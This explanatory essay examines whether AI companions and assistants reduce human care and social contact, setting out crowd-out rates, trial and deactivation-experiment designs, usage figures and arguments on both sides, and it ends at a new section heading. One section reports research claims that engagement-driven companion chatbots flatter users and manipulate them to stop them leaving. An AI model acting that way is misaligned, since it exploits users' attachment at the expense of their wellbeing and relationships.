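# Does AI assistance crowd out human care and social contact?

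## What crowding out means and how it is tested

Crowding out is a fall in human care or contact that results from the arrival of another source of help. Economists took the term from public finance, where it describes private spending that shrinks as government spending grows. They use it to ask whether families do less for an ageing parent once the state sends a care worker. Researchers now ask whether people who talk to a chatbot, or get help from one, end up with less help and company from other people. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 69% of US adults predicted that AI will weaken the bonds between people a lot or somewhat, but the poll did not measure whether it does.

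Suppose an 82-year-old widow lives alone, and her daughter visits for about three hours every Sunday to help with chores and have coffee. In the spring, her son buys her an AI companion, a chatbot made or used mainly for company, friendship, romance or emotional support. She talks to it for about an hour a day. By autumn, the Sunday visits last two and a half hours. The companion may have caused the visits to get shorter, but the daughter may also have changed jobs, or the mother may need less help now that her hip has healed. Measuring the companion's effect requires a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened that same autumn without it. Nobody can observe the counterfactual for one family, so researchers can only estimate the effect across many families.

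### Substitutes, complements and the crowd-out rate

One source of help is a substitute for another if using it more lowers use of the other, and a complement if using it more raises use of the other. The same device can be either. If the widow tells the companion her news and then has nothing left to say on the phone, it is a substitute for her daughter's calls. If it reminds her that her granddaughter had an exam, and she rings to ask how it went, it is a complement. In *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, a plan for a trial of daily AI conversations in France, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) set out both predictions before collecting results. Talking to an AI might help people cope and so strengthen their friendships, or it might become a comfortable alternative to the effort of seeing anyone. They call the direction of the effect theoretically ambiguous.

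The crowd-out rate puts a number on the loss:

crowd-out rate = −ΔH / ΔA

Here ΔA is the change in hours of the new help, and ΔH is the change in hours of human care or contact that the new help causes. The minus sign makes the rate positive when care or contact falls. Suppose a local council starts sending an elderly man 10 hours a week of paid care, meaning care by workers, whether he or the state pays for it. In response, his relatives cut their family care, which is unpaid care by relatives, friends or neighbours, by 3 hours. The rate is 3/10, or 30%, and the man still receives 7 more hours of care than he otherwise would. A rate of 100% would mean the new hours only replace old ones, and a negative rate would mean the paid care is a complement. The 30% is only an illustration, and the real rate has to be measured.

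The gain of 7 hours treats an hour of laundry and an hour of conversation as the same thing. They are different goods, and one can rise while the other falls:

| Hours per week | Without paid care | With paid care | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks by paid workers | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Practical tasks by relatives | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Company from relatives | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Total | 8 | 15 | +7 |

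This man is cleaner and better fed, but he has lost two thirds of his family's company. Paid workers chat too, so a fuller count would include some of their ten hours as company. Relatives who no longer have to do the laundry might instead drop five hours of chores and add two of conversation. The crowd-out rate is 30% in both cases.

The formula has a further weakness when the new help is AI, because many hours of use can make a large loss look small. The widow's companion runs for 7 hours a week and her visits have shrunk by half an hour, so even if the companion caused all of the loss, the rate is only 0.5/7, about 7%. Yet she has lost a sixth of the only visit she gets. Hours with a chatbot cost almost nothing, and every extra hour of idle chat lowers the rate without restoring any of the visit. The rate can also make a loss look too large when the new help is telecare, the alarms, sensors,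 calls and screens used to watch over or help a person from a distance. The owner of an emergency pendant may press it for a few minutes a year, so if her family stops ringing every evening because she wears it, the rate runs to thousands of per cent. For AI and telecare, the hours lost are worth stating on their own, next to the rate or in place of it.

### Who cuts the contact

Three parties can reduce the widow's human contact: she can, her daughter can, and so can whatever organisation pays for her care.

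AI may crowd out human care because the person seeking help prefers it. In *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a seven-country study of AI used for emotional support, users rated round-the-clock availability highest (4.26 out of 5), followed by low cost (4.12). A relative with a job can't match AI on either. People can also develop this preference without first looking for company. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues describe someone who asks a chatbot to help word a tense email, vents about the colleague while doing so, and gets a warm reply. They argue that each good experience like this makes the person more likely to turn to the AI next time and less likely to turn to a human.

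The person who gives help may cut back even though the recipient wants as much as before. For example, a daughter who hears that her mother "has someone to talk to now" might feel less guilty about skipping a Sunday visit. She may think there is less reason to go, or she may have become less willing to go. Psychologists and economists call this change in willingness motivation crowding when it follows a payment, a penalty or another outside intervention.

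The organisation that pays for care may decide for both mother and daughter. A council that funds a weekly half-hour visit from a care worker can conclude that a talking device can replace the visit and send the worker elsewhere, even if both women object.

Experiments on AI test some of these three decisions better than others. A typical experiment recruits individual chatbot users online, changes their habits for two to four weeks and questions them afterwards. This can detect a change in what the help-seeker does. It will mostly miss a change in what the daughter does, because she is not in the study and may not know about it. It is also too short to detect a change in the council's care plans, which are not rewritten within a month. If such an experiment finds no lost contact, the daughter's and the council's decisions remain untested.

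### Loneliness and social isolation

Loneliness is the feeling of having less company, or worse company, than one wants. Social isolation is having little contact with people, regardless of how one feels about it. A student in a crowded house can be lonely, and a retired man who sees only his sister, once a month, can be isolated but content.

Fréget and colleagues plan to measure both. For loneliness they use a standard three-question scale on how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. For isolation they count the lunches and dinners a person ate alone in the past week and the number of times he or she met friends or relatives from outside the household. (They call this second group "objective loneliness"; "social isolation" is the clearer name.)

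An AI companion could make the widow feel less lonely in October than in March while also reducing how often she sees her daughter. People who value company only for how it feels will count that as a gain, but others will not, because they think the relationship matters in itself or worry that nobody will notice when the widow stops eating. Some people have little contact to lose. One respondent to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University in the United States, described "a very isolated life" due to health conditions and said that AI filled the gap. Without AI, that person may well have no company.

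Hours of care are a third outcome, and they are not closely related to either isolation or loneliness. A man can receive 15 hours a week of help with washing, dressing and cooking and still be both isolated and lonely.

### How researchers estimate the counterfactual

The crudest method compares people who use AI a lot with people who do not. It cannot separate cause from effect, because people who are already lonely may turn to chatbots.

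A longitudinal survey improves on this by questioning the same people more than once. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, at two points in time. They asked how much people used it for companionship, entertainment, productivity or curiosity, and both times had them describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords. Repeated answers can show researchers whether companionship use comes before or after a drop in human contact, but they cannot rule out a common cause. For example, a divorce between the two surveys could lead someone to use a chatbot and also shrink their circle of friends.

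A randomised trial deals with common causes by assigning the new help at random. With enough people, divorces, new jobs and healed hips will be about equally common in both groups, so a later difference in contact reflects the new help. Fréget and colleagues plan to recruit 10,000 adults and ask a random half to have at least one short personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while the other half carry on as usual.

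Trials need that many people because the effects may be small. Researchers usually express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of the typical spread of scores in a group. A shift of 0.3 SD would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd, while a shift of 0.06 SD would move them only to about the 52nd. The French trial has enough people to detect an effect of 0.06 SD reliably. A trial a tenth of the size could easily miss it, and the researchers might then report that AI made no difference.

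People in a trial do not always do what the researchers ask, so there are two effects to estimate. The effect of assignment is the average difference between everyone randomly assigned to the treatment group and everyone in the comparison group, whether or not they complied. The effect of use is the average effect on those who took up the treatment. Suppose a trial gives AI companions to 100 older people and compares them with 100 who get none. Sixty use the device and forty never do. If the treatment group averages 12 minutes less human contact a week than the comparison group, the effect of assignment is −12 minutes a week. If being given the device did not affect the forty who never used it, the sixty who did lost an average of 12/0.6, or 20, minutes a week each.

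A council considering whether to hand out such devices needs to know the effect of assigning one, while a person deciding whether to use the device needs to know the effect of using it. Going from 12 to 20 also assumes that an unused device changes nothing, which is false if families and payers crowd out care. The daughter may visit less because she knows the device is there, and the council may cancel visits to everybody who received one, whether or not they use it.

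A deactivation experiment randomly assigns existing users to stop using a technology for a time, whereas the usual trial assigns people to use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one with 625 American ChatGPT users, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. ChatGPT is an AI assistant, a general-purpose system used mainly for tasks. The treatment group gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the control group for one day. The researchers had the control group abstain briefly to make participants less likely to give the answers they thought were expected, and to keep dropout similar in the two groups. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT histories for lapses. Of the treatment participants who completed the final survey, 81% complied fully.

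Zhao and colleagues argue that this design will become more necessary as non-users become scarce, an argument supported by Rainie and Anderson's finding that 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in the past week. A deactivation experiment can also study people with established habits of AI use, which a trial with beginners cannot. But it measures what people regain when they stop using AI, which may differ from what they lost when they started. Someone who lost touch with a friend over two years may not renew the friendship within two weeks. The sample is also selective, because Zhao and colleagues included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week and so left out anyone who would have wanted more money.

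Researchers cannot randomly withdraw pensioners' care for years, so research on paid care relies on natural experiments, in which a rule or an accident determines who receives it. For example, one county might offer free home care from age 75 and a neighbouring county from age 80. Researchers can then compare how much family care 77-year-olds receive on either side of the border. The comparison is valid only if nothing else that affects family care differs across the border.

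An instrumental variable is a factor that changes how much of the new help people use and affects human care only through that use. Distance to the nearest care agency is a possible example, since households close to one buy more paid care. Researchers compare households at different distances and divide the difference in family care by the difference in paid care, as in the device trial, but with distance replacing the coin toss. The estimate is wrong if distance also affects family care directly, for example because remote households live farther from their children and get fewer visits. Even a sound estimate describes only the households whose use of paid care depends on distance.

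### How common emotional and companion use is

Estimates of how many people use AI for company vary several-fold, mostly because researchers ask about different things. The Imagining the Digital Future Center classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as AI companion users in May 2026. It counted anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment. Of this group, 66% had used AI for entertainment, 32% had discussed their feelings with it, 20% had used it when lonely and 9% had engaged in romantic chat. The last three groups make up roughly 9%, 5% and 2% of all adult internet users. The share classed as companion users was 38% among people aged 30 to 49 and 14% among those 65 and over.

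Other surveys give widely varying estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support or companionship. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites findings that 16% of US adults have used AI for social companionship, 24% have used chatbots for mental health, and about 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes in a given week. Among American teenagers, one survey found 13% using it for emotional support and another found 52% using it regularly for companionship. That gap is due more to how the questions were worded than to how teenagers use AI.

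Company logs give much lower figures, since they count messages or conversations and not people. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. Anthropic found that 2.9% of conversations with its AI assistant Claude had an emotional or psychological motive, including advice about other people, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay. The figures also depend on how categories are defined. In OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a looser category called "Expressing", which includes personal reflection, exploration and play, makes up 11% of use. None of these counts covers dedicated companion apps such as Replika, whose maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025.

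About 2 to 3% of the messages people send to general-purpose assistants are emotional, yet Shi and colleagues cite a nationally representative US survey in which around 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support. Both figures can be true if those users send emotional messages only occasionally. For example, if 100 users each send 100 messages a month and 25 of them send a dozen emotional messages each, that makes 300 out of 10,000, or 3%. The deactivation experiment shows the same pattern. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected, but only a fifth of participants said they had never used AI for social purposes. Many more people use AI in these ways than the share of messages suggests, though they spend less time on it than a figure like 25% might imply.

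Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) cites a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, in which 33% said that they had an AI companion and around 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. At least a quarter of the sample therefore had both, but neither figure shows whether anyone sees less of other people. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey of American companion users, 59% would rather talk to friends and family, 27% valued both about equally and 11% chose AI. The timing of use is a little less reassuring. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) finds that the personal share of Claude conversations, which is around 35% on weekdays, rises to just under 50% at weekends, when friends and relatives are most likely to be free. Use also shifts towards emotional support at weekends.

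## The case that AI takes the place of people

Most American users of AI companions would still rather talk to friends and family than to an AI. People who think AI takes the place of human company can accept this. They argue that someone may turn to a chatbot at eleven at night because a friend is asleep, and that after a few hundred such nights the friendship may weaken.

The best-known defender of this position is Sherry Turkle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has studied how people relate to computers since the late 1970s. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, she describes a "flight from conversation". Her fieldwork in homes, schools and workplaces persuaded her that people most want to avoid the stress of talking face to face. In the 2010s they mostly avoided it by texting. A chatbot carries even less risk, because there is nobody to offend. This kind of fieldwork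 can show why someone dreads a phone call, but it can't measure how many calls AI has replaced.

### Why a person becomes the harder option

An hour with a chatbot, like an hour spent on any pastime, has to come from some other activity. Shi and colleagues offer a reason to think it comes from time with people in particular, which is that an AI system is easier to talk to than a friend. A friend may be asleep, at work or distracted. Even when she is free, confiding in her risks embarrassment, and doing it too much can burden the friendship. An AI system answers at once, at any hour, and never gets tired. Friends are no harder to reach than before, but people now have an easier alternative.

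Shi and colleagues expect that once people start turning to AI for comfort, little will interrupt the habit. A coworker who listened well on Monday may be busy on Thursday, while a chatbot will be much the same on both days. Their evidence includes a month-long study in which daily personal conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's stated preference away from human listeners, though people may not act on that preference.

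Some users describe AI taking the place of people in their own lives. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), people with companion chatbots found human relationships demanding by comparison, and the stigma of having an AI companion gave some another reason to reach out less. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), some young adults with AI partners described one-sided relationships in which they could attend almost entirely to their own needs, and others said they were spending more and more time with the AI at the expense of friends. Turkle told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that people start to judge human company by what a chatbot can deliver. Interviews with people this attached to a chatbot show that AI displaces human contact for some users, but not how common this is.

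### Company that takes the edge off

The discomfort of loneliness prompts people to ring someone or accept an invitation they would otherwise turn down. If a chatbot relieves that discomfort first, they may never make the call. Bloom (2025), in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*, warns that the discomfort shapes people in ways they don't recognise, and that they may not like what they become without it. One user of the companion app Replika, quoted in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, did not really see the need for having friends.

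Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, compares chatbots to potato chips in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She says a starving person should eat chips, but nobody should let them replace better food. Dunn and Dunigan Folk followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). A rise in social chatbot use predicted a later rise in emotional isolation, but not a significant fall on a broader measure of how connected people felt. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

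Bloom's worry and Dunn's imply different changes in loneliness. As AI users see fewer people, they should become less lonely if AI satisfies the need for company, but lonelier if the relief is only temporary. Human contact falls in both cases, so loneliness scores alone can't show whether AI has replaced it.

### Favours that nobody asks for any more

A man who wants to know how long to soak chickpeas might once have rung his mother, and they would have talked about chickpeas for two minutes and other things for eighteen. If he asks ChatGPT instead, he has his answer in seconds and no particular reason to ring her that day.

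Zhao and colleagues argue that much social contact depends on errands like this one. Choosing a product or brainstorming for work is not a social activity, but it gives people an occasion to talk, and they point to earlier research in which even brief exchanges with strangers improved mood and the sense of belonging. Their argument therefore also covers people who have never wanted company from a machine and use AI only for recipes and spreadsheets. Zhao and colleagues found some support for it when their participants gave up AI for two weeks and met more people in person.

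When someone talks to a chatbot instead of calling their mother, she loses the call too, even if she has never used a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* argues that when users spend time with an AI companion instead of relatives and friends, those people lose company and support. Unlike a telephone, a chatbot can take up someone's attention without connecting them to anyone else. The paper connects this loss with political scientist Robert Putnam's argument that taking part in social life sustains trust and reciprocity in a community. It is still unclear whether AI use has spread widely and deeply enough to affect whole communities.

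Relying on AI may weaken people's social skills as well as their relationships. Turkle values the friction of dealing with someone different from oneself, because people learn to understand others by putting up with it. Shi and colleagues expect people who take their troubles to AI to have fewer chances to practise the skills that close relationships require. If so, the effect reinforces itself, because people who are out of practice find human conversation harder, which makes the chatbot more attractive.

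The claim that AI harms social skills or replaces socialising is the least tested part of the argument. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that the two strongest studies suggesting these effects are a four-week trial and a twelve-month survey, and that neither compared AI with a non-AI alternative. It also cites a survey in which 18% of teenagers used AI companions to practise social interactions, which might improve their skills.

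### What companies gain from longer use

A friend who thinks you should make up with your sister will probably say so, and will eventually want to end the conversation. A company that earns more when people stay has a reason to build a chatbot that keeps them talking and doesn't encourage them to repair other relationships. Shi and colleagues argue that the pressure to increase engagement, measured by time spent, messages sent and return visits, makes chatbots more flattering. They also cite evidence that companion platforms use manipulative tactics to keep users who try to leave. A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations can deepen users' attachment to it.

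The market could be large. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about fifteen, though he added that computers won't replace human friendships, according to the Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy*. In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*, an interview with Laine Perfas (2026), Turkle objected that society is cutting funds for therapy and social work while technology companies present chatbots as the remedy. Her objection is to the decisions of those who fund care, so it would hold even if no user preferred a chatbot to a person.

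The commercial argument explains why a company would want long sessions, but not what those sessions replace. An app would make just as much money if all its users had given up television for it instead of time with people.

### The social displacement hypothesis

Researchers had a similar dispute about the internet, over what they call the social displacement hypothesis. *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being* (Hall and Liu, 2022) defines it for social media as the claim that time spent there replaces face-to-face time, particularly with close friends and family, and so reduces well-being.

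The hypothesis became prominent through HomeNet, a Carnegie Mellon University project that gave Pittsburgh families a computer and internet access in 1995 and 1996. Kraut, Patterson and Lundmark, with three co-authors, reported on 169 people in 73 households in *Internet paradox* (1998). Those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families at home, their social circles shrank, and they grew lonelier and more depressed. This was a paradox because they had used the internet largely to communicate. Kraut later co-authored both the ChatGPT deactivation experiment and *Living with AI Companions*.

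He also helped revise the original result. In *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues followed 208 of the HomeNet participants into 1998 and found that, apart from increased stress, the harms had not lasted. Greater internet use was linked to more loneliness in the first period but not in the second. They also followed 446 people from households that had recently bought a computer or a television. Over a year, those who used the internet more gained larger social circles and spent slightly more time face to face with friends and family. Extraverts benefited most, while introverts who used it heavily tended to become lonelier.

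Neither study was a randomised trial. Kiesler and colleagues tried to run one by giving free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers. But within six months 84% of the other half had got online anyway, compared with 94% of those given free service, so the two groups differed too little in internet access for a useful comparison.

Hall and Liu reviewed the later evidence on social media and found very little direct or causal evidence that it displaces face-to-face contact. Jeffrey Hall had plotted official time-use figures for the United States, Britain and Australia from 1995 to 2021. The University of Kansas' *In-person socialization down, but social media isn’t to blame, researcher says* (2022) reports that face-to-face time fell at a similar rate in all three countries, starting well before social media. Hall thinks longer hours of work and commuting explain the fall better.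 People were also speaking less before ChatGPT existed. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of audio recordings in which people spoke about 28% fewer words a day in 2019 than in 2005. A fall in human contact since 2019 is therefore weak evidence against AI unless it is steeper than the earlier fall.

The harms in the HomeNet study appeared among beginners and faded within about three years, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from a new user's first few weeks with AI. But there seems to be a sound reason to doubt that AI's effects will fade in the same way. Kiesler and colleagues note that few of the participants' friends and relatives were online in 1995, so going online may at first have pulled participants away from them. Later, participants could use the internet to contact those friends. Wider adoption of chatbots brings no comparable change, because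 a chatbot user still isn't talking to a friend. This argument isn't conclusive, since Kiesler and colleagues could not tell whether the internet had changed or its users had learned to handle it, and AI users may learn too.

### The hour may come from television

The displacement argument is weakest on what people would otherwise have done with the time they spend on AI. In the Kiesler study, television was the only home activity that declined overall as households came online. Hall suspects that time on social media replaced time spent on television, paid work and chores. Someone who talks to a chatbot late at night might otherwise have watched television.

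Suppose a woman starts talking to an AI for an hour each evening. She used to spend 45 minutes of that hour watching television, ten scrolling on her phone and five talking to her sister on the phone. The crowd-out rate, meaning the share of her AI time that replaces human contact, is 5/60, or about 8%.

Counting the minutes people spend with AI can completely miss a loss of human contact. A woman might settle a question with an AI in five minutes instead of calling her sister for half an hour. She may spend the other 25 minutes watching television, so her AI use, television viewing and time alone all rise together. The displacement argument can therefore hold even if chatbots take up little of people's time, but its defenders then have to show that people ask each other for less.

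Zhao and colleagues raise a more hopeful possibility, that AI speeds up work and people spend the time they save with others. But Hall says that when people no longer had to commute during the pandemic, they spent the time working rather than socialising more.

### What the position predicts

Three predictions follow from the argument, and each could fail:

| Prediction | What would count against it |
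|---|---|
| People who take up AI spend less time with others in person than they otherwise would, and people who stop using it spend more | In-person time stays the same, and the hours come from television, scrolling or being alone |
| People ask friends, relatives and colleagues for less advice, comfort and practical help | Requests hold steady, or AI users ask people for more |
| The loss grows over months and years of use | The loss fades, as the HomeNet harms did |

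Testing the first prediction requires an estimate of how much time people would have spent face to face without AI, because that time was already falling. The second is harder to test with ordinary surveys, which measure how often people met but seldom how often one of them asked for something. A fall in requests would also be hard to interpret without a record of contact, since the man with the chickpeas may ring his mother just as often and talk about something else.

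The third prediction separates two versions of the argument. If AI displaces people mainly by taking up time, the heaviest daily users should lose the most contact. If it does so by changing habits and leading people to neglect their relationships, years of use should matter more than hours per day. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, while daily hours made no difference. That fits the habit version better, but the prediction is about contact rather than loneliness.

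## The case that AI adds to human care or fills a gap

People who defend AI as company or as help with care make three claims. The gap claim is that many users have nobody to call when they talk to a chatbot, for example late at night, so they lose no human contact. The time claim is that AI does chores and paperwork, which frees time to spend with other people. The support claim is that AI steadies users, lets them practise hard conversations and encourages them to turn to the people in their lives. Each claim can be true without the others, since a chatbot that saves time on insurance forms, for example, may still be poor company.

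### Company where there was none

Mark Zuckerberg, who has a product to sell, argues that AI can fill a gap in social contact. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that people have less connection than they want, but his figure of fewer than three friends for the average American looks too low. Quartz traces it to a 2023 Pew survey in which 40% of American adults had three or fewer close friends and 38% had five or more, so the typical person had about four. His argument doesn't depend on a low average, and it applies best to the 8% who said they had no close friends.

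Public agencies make the same claim about older people. Greg Olsen, who runs New York State's office for the aging, told Fortune (2023) that he wished he could snap his fingers and make a person appear at the home of every older adult without family or friends. In 2022 his state began a pilot of ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for older people who live alone. Washington State followed in 2024, and in 2026 its Medicaid programme (public health insurance for people on low incomes) began paying for the device. Agencies like these know their clients better than Zuckerberg does, but those that are short of human visitors also have reasons of their own to want the robot to work.

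The academic support comes largely from Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. Knowledge at Wharton reports that in their experiments, a short chat with an empathetic chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Even Bloom, who warns against curing loneliness with AI, earlier co-wrote a paper in support of AI companionship. "In Praise of Empathic A.I." argued that chatbots could in some ways be better company than many real people.

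Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center for Bioethics, defends AI companionship within narrow limits. In *The reality of AI's promise to curb older adults' loneliness* (Mikhail, 2025), she gave the example of someone whose partner has died and who could go all day with no one to talk to. She said a chatbot can't replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing." She added that it doesn't help the person if caregivers retreat because of the chatbot, and she worries that society will stop investing in the social side of old age. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) calls companion robots an adaptive tool, not a solution. Two of its seven authors work for Intuition Robotics, which makes the companion robot ElliQ, and one of them is the company's chief executive.

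If the user would otherwise have had no human contact, the crowd-out rate is zero however long the conversations last. But someone who has no company now might have found it later without AI. A widow who sees nobody in March, for example, might have joined a choir in June because she was lonely. The psychologist Julianne Holt-Lunstad, who shares Bloom's worry, told Fortune that AI may be "just dampening the signal" to look for company. This is the main objection to the claim that AI fills a gap, and it is stronger for people who could act on the signal, such as a 25-year-old who has just moved to a new city. A housebound woman of 88 whose friends have died mostly can't act on it, so leaving her lonely would not get her company.

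Many users also lack company for only an evening at a time. Brenda Lam, a 69-year-old retired banker in Singapore, has family and friends close by, and told Mikhail that her chatbot is a bit like a replacement when friends aren't available. She loses no human contact if she still calls a friend the next day.

Visitors also provide more than conversation. Walter Boot, a psychologist at Weill Cornell Medicine, points out that they can see that something needs repairing or that the person they are visiting looks ill.

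### The task-specific model of care

Researchers on ageing have long disagreed about how family care and paid care fit together. In the task-specific model, families and professionals each do what they do best. A nurse dresses a wound and a care worker helps with washing, while a daughter keeps her mother company and notices that she has stopped reading. The two kinds of care would then rarely compete. Saloniki, Nizalova and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of formal care on informal care for people over 75*, call this "mixed responsibility" and cite a five-country study that supports it. However, their own English data suggest that paid care partly replaces care from people in the same household.

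Under this model, AI would handle reminders, forms and comparisons of health plans, while relatives would provide company. The model therefore fits AI assistants better than AI companions, which provide company themselves. Defenders of AI companions can instead cite the hierarchical compensatory model, in which older people seek help first from a spouse, then from children, then from other relatives and friends, and last from services. If older people turn to AI last, it fills gaps. Shi and colleagues expect nearly the reverse, with people trying the chatbot first because it is the easiest to reach.

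Family and paid carers usually share some tasks. *Individual determinants of task division in older adults' mixed care networks* (2014) examined 458 Dutch cases in which an older person had both kinds of care. Relatives and professionals shared both personal care, such as washing, and household tasks, such as shopping, in 39% of cases. They shared neither in only 14%.

Helping someone with a task also means keeping them company. If software pays the bills that a daughter used to sort out when she visited her mother, she may spend more time chatting with her mother or leave an hour earlier, and the task-specific model doesn't predict which.

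### Hours saved and where they go

The time claim predates chatbots. Gershuny (2002), in *Web-use and Net-nerds*, reasoned that a faster way of doing something frees time if people want only a fixed amount of the result, as happened when societies needed fewer hours to produce food, but takes up more time if the improvement makes them want more, as happened with home entertainment after radio and television. Filling in a tax return faster seems to free time, since few people will do a second one because the first was quick, whereas AI companions may well lead people to spend more time chatting.

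Gershuny tested the idea for internet use with British time diaries from 1999 to 2001, in a programme funded by the telephone company BT. People who started using the web became no less sociable, and spent more time on outings such as films and restaurant meals. In *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability*, Nie, Hillygus and Erbring (2008) also used time diaries but found that internet use at home strongly reduced time with friends and family. Gershuny's study is better evidence of cause because it followed the same people over time, though he conceded that the effects he could detect so early were very small.

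*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for AI. It tracks browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Households that already spent their time on tasks ChatGPT does well were more likely to adopt it, so the study uses each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as an instrumental variable for adoption. Adoption greatly increased time on leisure sites but did not change time on productive tasks such as education and job search. Blank and colleagues infer that people got more done in the same time, and estimate that ChatGPT made these tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. Stanford University (2026), reporting the study, mentions more time to "hang out with friends or watch a movie."

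The study covers neither phones nor offline activity, so it can't show whether anyone saw a friend. It also doesn't show that people saved time, because time on productive tasks, including time on ChatGPT, did not fall, while total browsing rose. The extra leisure browsing must have replaced something outside those browsers, possibly television, sleep or time with other people.

More screen time need not mean much less time with other people. Nieman Lab reported figures from the economist Scott Wallsten in which each hour of online leisure is associated with about three fewer minutes of socialising offline. That loss is small, but the claim that AI frees up time for human contact implies a gain.

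People are also likely to spend time saved by AI on more work. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, analysed diaries that Americans kept between 2004 and 2023. After ChatGPT's release, being in a job at the 75th percentile of AI exposure rather than the 25th was associated with a 3.75-hour increase in the working week. People in exposed jobs mostly gave up leisure away from screens, including socialising. Jiang and colleagues suggest that AI makes an hour of work more valuable and easier for employers to monitor, and that many workers lack the bargaining power to take the gain as free time. The study measured each occupation's exposure to AI, not whether the diarist used it, and the data cover only ChatGPT's first year.

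Suh and Oh (2026) found in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* that AI cut Korean workers' working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The workers took most of that gain as leisure on the job. They could use it to chat with a colleague or phone home, but not to have lunch with a parent, because they were still at work.

An experiment on social media also provides some evidence of how people use freed time. Hall, Johnson and Ross randomly assigned 135 people to carry on as usual or to give up social media for one to four weeks. Those who gave it up spent the time mainly on browsing, work, childcare, cooking and cleaning. Some of the time therefore went to caring for others, but seeing friends was not among the main uses.

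The claim that AI frees up time for human contact is more convincing for family carers than for office workers. Berlinger hopes that AI will cut the paperwork that comes with old age, which falls disproportionately on daughters. If AI spares a daughter from spending the first hour of her Sunday visit on hold to an insurer, she can easily spend that hour with her mother, because she is already in the room. Her total hours of care stay the same, but she spends more of them talking. But Berlinger also expects that the family caregiver will have to provide IT support for the chatbot.

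### Practice, encouragement and the return to people

Zuckerberg told Patel that one of the main uses of Meta AI is talking through difficult conversations, such as one with a girlfriend or a boss. Suppose a man has not spoken to his brother since a quarrel a year ago. He asks an AI how to begin, tries out a few openings and finally calls him. The AI has then added a conversation that would not otherwise have happened, so it complements human contact even though he spent twenty minutes with it first.

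A company can also design its product to encourage human contact. Intuition Robotics' code of ethics includes a principle called "Human Connection First". Under this principle, ElliQ creates opportunities for users to interact with other people, for example by suggesting a call to a relative, and limits how often it starts a conversation each day. The code describes the company's intentions but gives no data on how many calls users make. Berlinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has long-term data on how older adults or their caregivers use AI.

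The main objection is that people can talk to AI about a problem instead of dealing with it. The man might rehearse the call, feel better and never make it. In Louis Fréget's French trial, people assigned to daily AI conversations spent less time with friends and family. Fréget told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, that a possible explanation is that these conversations reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, and leave people a little less inclined to go out or call anyone.

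### What should happen if the claims are true

If AI fills a gap, people who take it up should spend as much time with others in person as before, and the benefits should go mainly to people without company. Harvard's D3 Institute cites early evidence that chatbots ease loneliness most among people who were most isolated to begin with. But steady contact is a weak test for this group, because someone who sees nobody can't see fewer people. A better test would compare how often isolated people with and without AI make a new friend or join a group over a year.

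If the time claim is right, in-person time should rise, and a diary could show how much of the saved time goes to people. If AI saves a carer two hours of paperwork a week and she spends half an hour more with her mother, a quarter of the saved time has gone to in-person contact. If she spends the two hours on overtime or video instead, AI has still made her more efficient, but the time claim has failed.

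If AI supports human contact, we would expect users to contact other people more often after talking to it, and to have more of the conversations they had been putting off. Evidence that users feel calmer or better prepared would not be enough to show this.

The French result is an average across the whole population, so it counts against the support claim for typical users but is weaker evidence about the gap claim. A small group with nobody to call could benefit while everyone else loses some contact. LeadingAge, an American association of care providers for older people, takes this narrower position and recommends AI companions only for specific individuals in specific circumstances. A state that offers the same device to every pensioner who lives alone would need evidence for a much broader claim, since many of those pensioners have friends.

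## Whether paid care reduces family care

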